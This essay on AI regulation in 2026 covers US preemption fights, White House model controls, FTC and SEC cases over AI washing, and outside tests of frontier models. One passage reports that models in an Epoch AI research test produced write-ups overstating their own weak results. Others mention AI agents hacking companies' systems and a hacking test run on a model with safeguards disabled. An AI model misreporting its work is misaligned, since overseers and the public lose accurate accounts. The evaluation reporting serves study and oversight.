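Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so much of the fight has been over state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the attempts to override them since December 2025. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) covers the House draft of June 2026, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) covers the Senate's version in September.

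| Date | Proposal or action | What the federal government would do in return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | The House votes for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI | Nothing comparable |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | Propose a national framework |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Set that standard |
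| June 2026 | A bipartisan House draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years | Require audits of four leading developers twice a year |
| September 2026 | A Senate draft would override state AI laws | Impose a duty of care on companies and block unsafe models |
| November 2026 | Representative Lori Trahan proposes to override only state laws weaker than a new federal one | Set a minimum that states could exceed |

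Supporters of the 2025 moratorium warned that without it the United States would lose to China, yet the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Abiri calls the national security argument "nearly irresistible", but it failed in that vote. By the following summer, proposals to override state laws also offered new federal controls. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group still thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

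None of the federal attempts had become law by the end of November 2026, but they may still have influenced the states. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and before any court had ruled. Governor Jared Polis had doubted the original law since signing it, so the suits may only have hastened a change he already wanted.

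### Europe's delays

The European Union has also become more hesitant. In early 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In November it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants. The rules would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

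The Commission wanted a delay partly to make Europe more competitive and partly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready. American pressure and fear of falling behind may have made the delay easier to accept, but the Commission might have needed one anyway.

### The controls of June 2026

In spring 2026 the Trump administration began to intervene in the AI industry, after promising to keep out of its way. Officials drafted an order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 90 days before release. Trump delayed signing it after the industry, including Sacks, objected, according to a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The version he signed on 2 June reduced the period to 30 days and stated that it did not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,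 or permitting". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls that clause the most important in the order.

Ten days later the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Meanwhile, under government pressure, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it didn't think this kind of process should become "the long-term default". Anthropic restored both Claude models on 1 July.

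The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left, both argue that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. In August the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for reviewing models but kept it secret. In September advocates wrote to Trump asking him to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

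### Voluntary promises at home and abroad

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Sacks treated it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility".

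The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking in unintended ways. In December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to set internal control standards and hold board reviews in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord remains non-binding, so a company could miss these deadlines without breaking the law.

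On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He plans to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he has indicated international principles should come before a British AI law. Seeking agreement first could persuade other countries to take part, but their reluctance could also delay regulation in Britain.

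### What did the race narrative cause?

The administration cited a race with China both when it removed rules and when it imposed them. In 2025 officials said regulation would cause America to lose its lead. In June 2026 the White House presented its order on early access as a way to ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI innovation" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). RANE, a risk consultancy, warned that the new restrictions could "hand Chinese rivals a victory".

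The models' new ability to hack is a better explanation for the 2026 policy change than the race narrative, which was there all along and so can't explain the change by itself. The Al Habtoor Research Centre writes that the administration went "from racing ahead to reining in" within weeks of that advance. Public opinion may have mattered too. In September, less than two months before the midterm elections, 55% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said slowing AI development would be good.

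Rivalry probably had more influence on the kind of controls officials chose. They were already using export controls on chips, so they could act against Anthropic without a new law. Fear of losing the lead may also explain why they asked for 30 days of access instead of 90. But companies would have preferred a shorter review even if China had no AI industry.

The administration was also divided. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a task force that must reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Internal drafts and messages might show whether officials changed the order because of China or donors, or because they thought a month was long enough.

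### Can exaggerated dangers mislead governments too?

*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, September 2023) warned that fear of a hypothetical superintelligence could distort policy. O'Shaughnessy, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggested that leaders ask whether this fear was diverting resources from known problems such as discrimination and privacy, justifying costly policies, or excluding people from the debate.

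Some of O'Shaughnessy's technical doubts now look too strong. He wrote that investments in self-driving cars had yet to pay off and that scientists, not autonomous machines, deserved the credit for discoveries attributed to AI. Waymo's driverless taxis and the AI disproof of Erdős's conjecture have since made both claims outdated. His doubts were reasonable in 2023, and he allowed that evidence for superintelligence might emerge. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, which shows that an AI can be dangerous in new ways without being superintelligent.

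He also criticised the White House commitments of 2023 for applying only to models more powerful than any then available. This left existing products largely uncovered, but more powerful models soon arrived, so preparing for them was sensible. The lack of enforcement now looks like the greater weakness.

His concern about exclusion has held up better. He predicted that if governments treated AI as a matter of national security, they would make decisions where civil society had little access. The secret framework of August 2026 is a clear example, though the danger that led to it was real.

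The evidence that talk of catastrophe pushes out other concerns is weaker. The AI Now Institute argues that such talk has often drawn attention away from existing harms and brought governments closer to the industry. But if fears of catastrophe had displaced other legislation, we would expect more laws about catastrophe. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI, while California's governor vetoed the bill about catastrophic risks. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about existential risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Legislators have limited time, though, so they may have to choose between problems even if voters worry about both.

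### Too early or too late

In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner observed that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, because money and habits later become tied to it. The same year David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described the resulting dilemma that a technology is hard to change by the time its effects are clear.

Hype makes AI harder to regulate, because it draws legislators' attention when they know least about what the technology will become. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. California's SB 1047 would have covered new models only if they cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after Governor Newsom vetoed it, DeepSeek matched one of OpenAI's best models with reported training costs of $6 million, though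 its total spending was probably much higher.

But waiting until people have stopped believing the promises is also risky. A disappointing product can make a whole technology seem harmless while its abilities continue to improve. The House draft of June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. A three-year freeze that began in June 2023, when GPT-4 was the best public model, would have ended in the month that the government made Anthropic withdraw its models.

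Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blames that month's confusion on earlier complacency. He told Politico, as PYMNTS reports, that because officials had dismissed the risks, they had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the experts they needed. Khan is criticising his successors, and a government centre was already testing models. But an agency can't quickly hire enough people who understand AI.

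Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law and hire people to enforce it, and clear evidence of a danger appears six months before the harm. The government then has to start a year and a half before it has the evidence. It could write a law that takes effect only if models pass a certain test, though the test would have to detect the danger reliably. It could also make a rule expire unless legislators renew it. Hiring experts and developing tests would be useful in either case, and wouldn't slow American companies.

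## How claims about AI can be checked and punished

American regulators punish exaggeration about AI under laws that predate electronic computers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices what companies tell customers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what they tell investors. Both have a good chance of winning a case against a company that lies about what its product does today, but much less chance against one that promises to transform civilization.

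### Which claims the law can reach

The FTC (1984) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for any factual claim about a product before they publish it. How much evidence they need depends on the claim, the cost of testing and the harm a false claim would do, among other things. If an advertisement says "tests prove" something, the advertiser must already have those tests. A company that publishes first and finds the evidence afterwards has still broken the law, though the FTC often won't bring a case if the claim turns out to be true. Apart from that leniency, the rule is similar to the test for an overpromise, which also depends on the grounds the speaker had when making the claim.

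The rule covers only factual claims. Tushnet (2019) explains in *On Puffery* that courts excuse puffery, meaning boasts that are too exaggerated or vague for a reasonable buyer to believe. But in its policy on deception, the FTC (1983) recalls rejecting this defense from a company that called a television aerial an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the company's other exaggerations more believable. An opinion can also be unlawful if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it.

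Some kinds of AI washing are much safer for a company than others. If a company relabels a fixed set of rules as "AI-powered", to use Elsayed's example, it makes a factual claim that a regulator can check. Elsayed also counts words such as "smart" and "intelligent" as AI washing when no technical detail comes with them, but a regulator would struggle to prove such vague descriptions false.

Securities law gives forecasts extra protection. Under the U.S. Code, shareholders who sue over a failed forecast lose if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, a legal study, argues that such warnings are a complete defence even if the company knew the forecast was false.

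The protection doesn't stop the SEC from suing. It also doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering or by private companies that don't report to the SEC, though people suing those companies would still have to prove fraud.

### Three sentences about bookkeeping

Imagine that a company listed on the stock market sells bookkeeping software and makes three claims about it.

| Claim | What the company needs | When someone could show it to be false |
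| --- | --- | --- |
| "Our software sorts 98% of receipts correctly." | Test results, before it publishes the claim | Today, with a box of receipts |
| "By June 2027 it will prepare your accounts without human help." | A reasonable basis if it tells customers; usually just proper warnings if it tells shareholders | July 2027, though a missed date doesn't prove that the company had no basis |
| "AI will make running a business effortless." | Perhaps only a sincere belief | Never, because it has no date and nobody can measure effortlessness |

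The third claim promises the most and is the hardest to challenge. It may attract the most money, since investors who believe the claim will expect the company to sell far more than receipt sorting. To punish the company, a regulator would probably have to show that executives didn't believe the claim, which usually requires internal documents.

Regulators can sometimes challenge a company's broad vision by acting against a smaller claim. DoNotPay, which sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", said that it would replace the $200 billion legal industry with AI. In September 2024, the FTC announced a case against the company, alleging that it had never tested whether its chatbot's output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop saying that its service could replace a professional unless it had evidence, though it could presumably still say that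 AI will transform the law one day.

### What regulators have done since 2024

The DoNotPay case was part of the FTC's Operation AI Comply campaign. Six months earlier, the SEC had brought its first cases over AI washing, against two investment advisers that had misdescribed their use of AI (Reuters, *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims*, 2024). *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the status of the main FTC cases in August 2026.

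| Company | What the regulator alleged | Payment | What customers paid or lost | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphia | Claimed uses of AI that it didn't make, from 2019 to 2023 | $225,000 | Unknown | Settled in March 2024 |
| Global Predictions | Misdescribed its use of AI | $175,000 | Unknown | Settled in March 2024 |
| DoNotPay | Never tested its "robot lawyer" against real ones | $193,000 | Unknown | Settled |
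| Ascend Ecom | Falsely said AI tools would earn customers thousands of dollars a month | Operators had to turn over assets | At least $25 million | Permanent ban in 2025 |
| FBA Machine | Falsely guaranteed income from AI-run online shops | $15.7 million, partly suspended | $15.9 million | Proposed settlement with a permanent ban |
| Workado | Overstated how well it could detect AI-written text | None | Unknown | Final order |
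| Air AI | Made false claims about earnings and refunds | $18 million, of which $50,000 is payable | About $19 million | Proposed settlement with a ban |
| CMG, a media company | Claimed to target advertisements by listening to conversations | $880,000 | Unknown | Proposed settlement |

According to the FTC, CMG and two smaller companies bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup as "Active Listening", a CMG service that did not listen to anyone.

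The SEC has also acted against Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. State of AI, a website that tracks these cases, calls this the first AI-washing action against a publicly traded company. The SEC found in January 2025 that people had to step in for most of the orders the AI was supposed to take. It imposed no fine, partly because Presto was in financial trouble.

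Lawyers disagree about how many AI-washing cases the FTC has brought. In August 2025 DLA Piper (2025) counted Air AI as the agency's fourth such case of that year and its twelfth since 2024. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, says that the FTC began more than a dozen in 2025 alone. The FTC would have had to file at least nine more cases in the last four months of 2025 to match both counts, so the lawyers are probably counting different things.

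None of the companies in the table builds leading AI models. By DLA Piper's count, seven of the first twelve FTC cases involved people selling business opportunities or coaching, who would probably have used some other trend in their pitches if AI hadn't been available. These cases are poor evidence for the claim in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) that competitive pressure causes AI washing, because they look more like ordinary scams than attempts to catch up with a rival.

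The change of government in 2025 narrowed the FTC's enforcement on AI but did not end it. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told the commission to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews, because the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone. The FTC has continued to pursue companies that make false claims about their own products. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which a company could break the law by misrepresenting how often its AI gives wrong answers. The policy could apply to the largest developers as well as to fraudsters.

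### Do the penalties exceed the gains?

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is larger than the gain. If regulators catch one offender in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain.

The FTC alleged that Air AI and its owners took roughly $19 million from customers, but the settlement requires them to pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest of the $18 million judgment. That is about a quarter of a cent for every dollar allegedly taken. They will also lose some income from the ban on selling business opportunities, and they may have spent much of the money on running the business. Still, a company that expects to have no money left by the time regulators act has little reason to fear a large fine.

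This comparison is impossible in most of the other cases. To estimate what DoNotPay gained, we would need to know how many subscribers would have signed up if it had called its product a form-filling tool. We would also need to know how many clients Delphia and Global Predictions would have attracted without their claims about AI. The gain from a leading developer's forecast about superintelligence is even harder to estimate, because investors who heard it also saw the company's revenue and used its products.

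### The pension fund's case against Apple

Apple's investors are also suing it over the delayed Siri, separately from the customers who settled for $250 million. The lead plaintiff is South Korea's National Pension Service, one of the world's largest pension funds. It filed a complaint in January 2026 against Apple and five current or former executives, including Tim Cook and Craig Federighi.

The fund's lawyers, Kessler Topaz, say in their summary *Apple, Inc.* that Apple announced the new Siri while it faced mounting "pressure from the market" to say something about AI. They allege that Apple "barely possessed a working prototype" and used mock-ups of "technology that did not exist". These accusations differ, since even a bad prototype is technology that exists. Federighi has said that Apple filmed real software.

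The law protects forecasts that come with adequate warnings, so the investors suing Apple may lose on the claim that Siri's new features would arrive with the iPhone 16, even though it was wrong. A fake demonstration would not have that protection, because it would misrepresent what Siri could already do. The investors normally have to make a detailed case about what executives knew before they can demand the internal documents that would show it.

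Apple shareholders suing the company for fraud over Siri AI may have lost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Star's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026). But the suit also accuses Apple of misleading investors about whether it was obeying a court order on its App Store, so only part of any loss could be due to Siri. Apple says the falls in its share price were temporary and that blaming them on fraud is a "massive and unsupported leap".

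The shareholders' losses don't measure Apple's gain either. When someone buys a share at an inflated price, the extra money normally goes to the seller. Apple would have gained in other ways, such as by selling more phones or paying staff in overvalued shares.

In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case over claims about Siri. Kessler Topaz reports that on 17 July the judge paused the case until the Supreme Court rules in the separate App Store dispute, and scheduled a conference for 2 February 2027.

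### What an outside test adds

The FTC's case against Workado was easier than most because the company had made a numerical claim. Workado said its AI-text detector was 98% accurate, but testing found it was only 53%, according to State of AI. Random guessing would have scored about 50% if the test contained equal numbers of human and AI texts.

Leading developers make claims that are much harder to test, such as that they are building automated AI researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested part of this idea. Human researchers had recently published a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked models that had not seen this method to invent one as good. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude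 Fable 5 only 2%.

The models' write-ups made these results sound better than they were. Epoch AI noticed because it measured the gain itself. A company that relied on such write-ups could announce a breakthrough that hadn't happened, even if every employee was honest. This new source of overpromising will matter more as models do more of the companies' research.

The test covered only one invention and was hard to repeat. Two newer models already had information about the human method, so their better results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it. AI can also speed up research without doing it alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR studied Anthropic in November and found AI capabilities improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's help with research. The uncertainty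 was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Enthusiasts and sceptics could both support their views with accurate quotations, from METR and Epoch AI respectively.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can hack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break through AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of these OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model tested in the same way, had always failed, which showed that Zero Energy wasn't simply too easy.

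### Who lets the testers in?

Outside testers usually need a company's permission to study its model, especially without safeguards. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that it had evaluated the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November report. There can be good reasons for this, since a report on hacking might help hackers, but readers can't tell whether a company removed something because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

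Money can also compromise testers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, the test on which it announced a striking score for o3, and had access to many of the problems. Epoch AI, which built the test, made the arrangement clear only after OpenAI's announcement. People comparing o3 with rival models should have been told about the arrangement, although it doesn't show that the score was false. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord will also depend on the companies they examine. Government testers such as AISI avoid that conflict, though they still need access to the companies' models.

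Even a good test doesn't stay useful for long. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test, Zero Energy, to last "for a lot longer". A perfect score also doesn't show how much more a model could do. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training.

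Some tests were poor from the start. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight tests of AI and verified only one. Three were flawed, and four came with too little information to judge.

### Six questions to ask

Readers who can't test a claim themselves can still learn a lot about it by asking six questions. The table applies them to the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-protected company network. Some answers come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

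| Question | Answer for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- |
| What exactly does the speaker claim? | The model took over a simulated network without human help. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. |
| Which version did the testers use? | One with its safeguards against hacking switched off, unlike the public version |
| How many attempts did they make? | 12, all successful |
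| Who checked? | A government institute |
| By what date could someone show the claim to be false? | Now, but only with access to the same model and a similar network |
| How have the speaker's earlier claims fared? | AISI underestimated how soon a model would solve Zero Energy. OpenAI's record is mixed, but the claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's word. |

The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is reassuring because a model with a success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of doing that (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). AISI also reported every run, so these 12 weren't picked from a larger set.

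The second answer depends on what the reader wants to know. AISI tested a version of the model that customers can't get, as Meta did for its Llama 4 score, but AISI said so openly. It wanted to find out what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

Other evidence suggests caution about how far the result extends. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside test of the slightly older Astra model on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category.

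GPT-6.2 Astra can probably break into a fairly secure network that nobody is watching, but we don't yet know how it would do against an alert security team. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the British government's cybersecurity agency has told organisations to reassess their defences now. That seems sensible despite the uncertainty, because an AI attack could come at night when the security team is asleep.

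OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra stays within the limits users set better than its predecessor did. This may be true, but part of the evidence is a simulation that OpenAI ran itself, so the answer to the fourth question is weaker.

### Would punishing forecasts silence warnings?

The largest promises are the hardest to challenge. One possible remedy is strict liability, which would make companies pay whenever a forecast fails, whatever they believed. But it would also punish honest forecasters, including people who warn of danger.

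The objection is sound. Suppose that making a forecast is worth 1 to the speaker and that being wrong costs a fine of 4. If p is the chance that the forecast comes true, it is worth making only if

1 > 4 × (1 − p),

which means that p must be above 75%. A researcher who sees a 30% chance of a serious accident next year would say nothing, although most people would want to know.

She could avoid the fine by saying there is a 30% chance of an accident instead of "there will be an accident", because one year without an accident can't prove her wrong. She could also say that AI may one day pose grave risks, which is even safer but much less useful. Companies would do the same with their promises. Strict liability would therefore produce more claims like the third bookkeeping claim and fewer like the second.

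Congress gave forecasts legal protection in 1995, partly in the hope that companies would publish more of them. According to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*, the SEC observed that companies did not improve the quality or quantity of their forecasts afterwards. One explanation was that courts had given little guidance on how the protection worked. Fear of lawsuits may not have been what kept companies from publishing more forecasts, or the protection may not have removed that fear. In either case, this doesn't show that companies would keep making forecasts under a much harsher rule.

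A better rule would punish speakers for making claims without a reasonable basis, as the FTC already does for advertising, rather than for being wrong. A company that gives customers a date would have to record why it believed that date. A company that warns of a dangerous model would have to keep its test results, and could show them to a regulator in confidence. The researcher would not be punished as long as she could explain her 30% estimate.

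The law could also require companies to correct a promised date once they know they will miss it. The protection for forecasts does not require this. Some companies would then refuse to give dates, as Apple did in 2025 after it broke its first promise about Siri. That was more useful to people deciding whether to buy a phone than another wrong date would have been.
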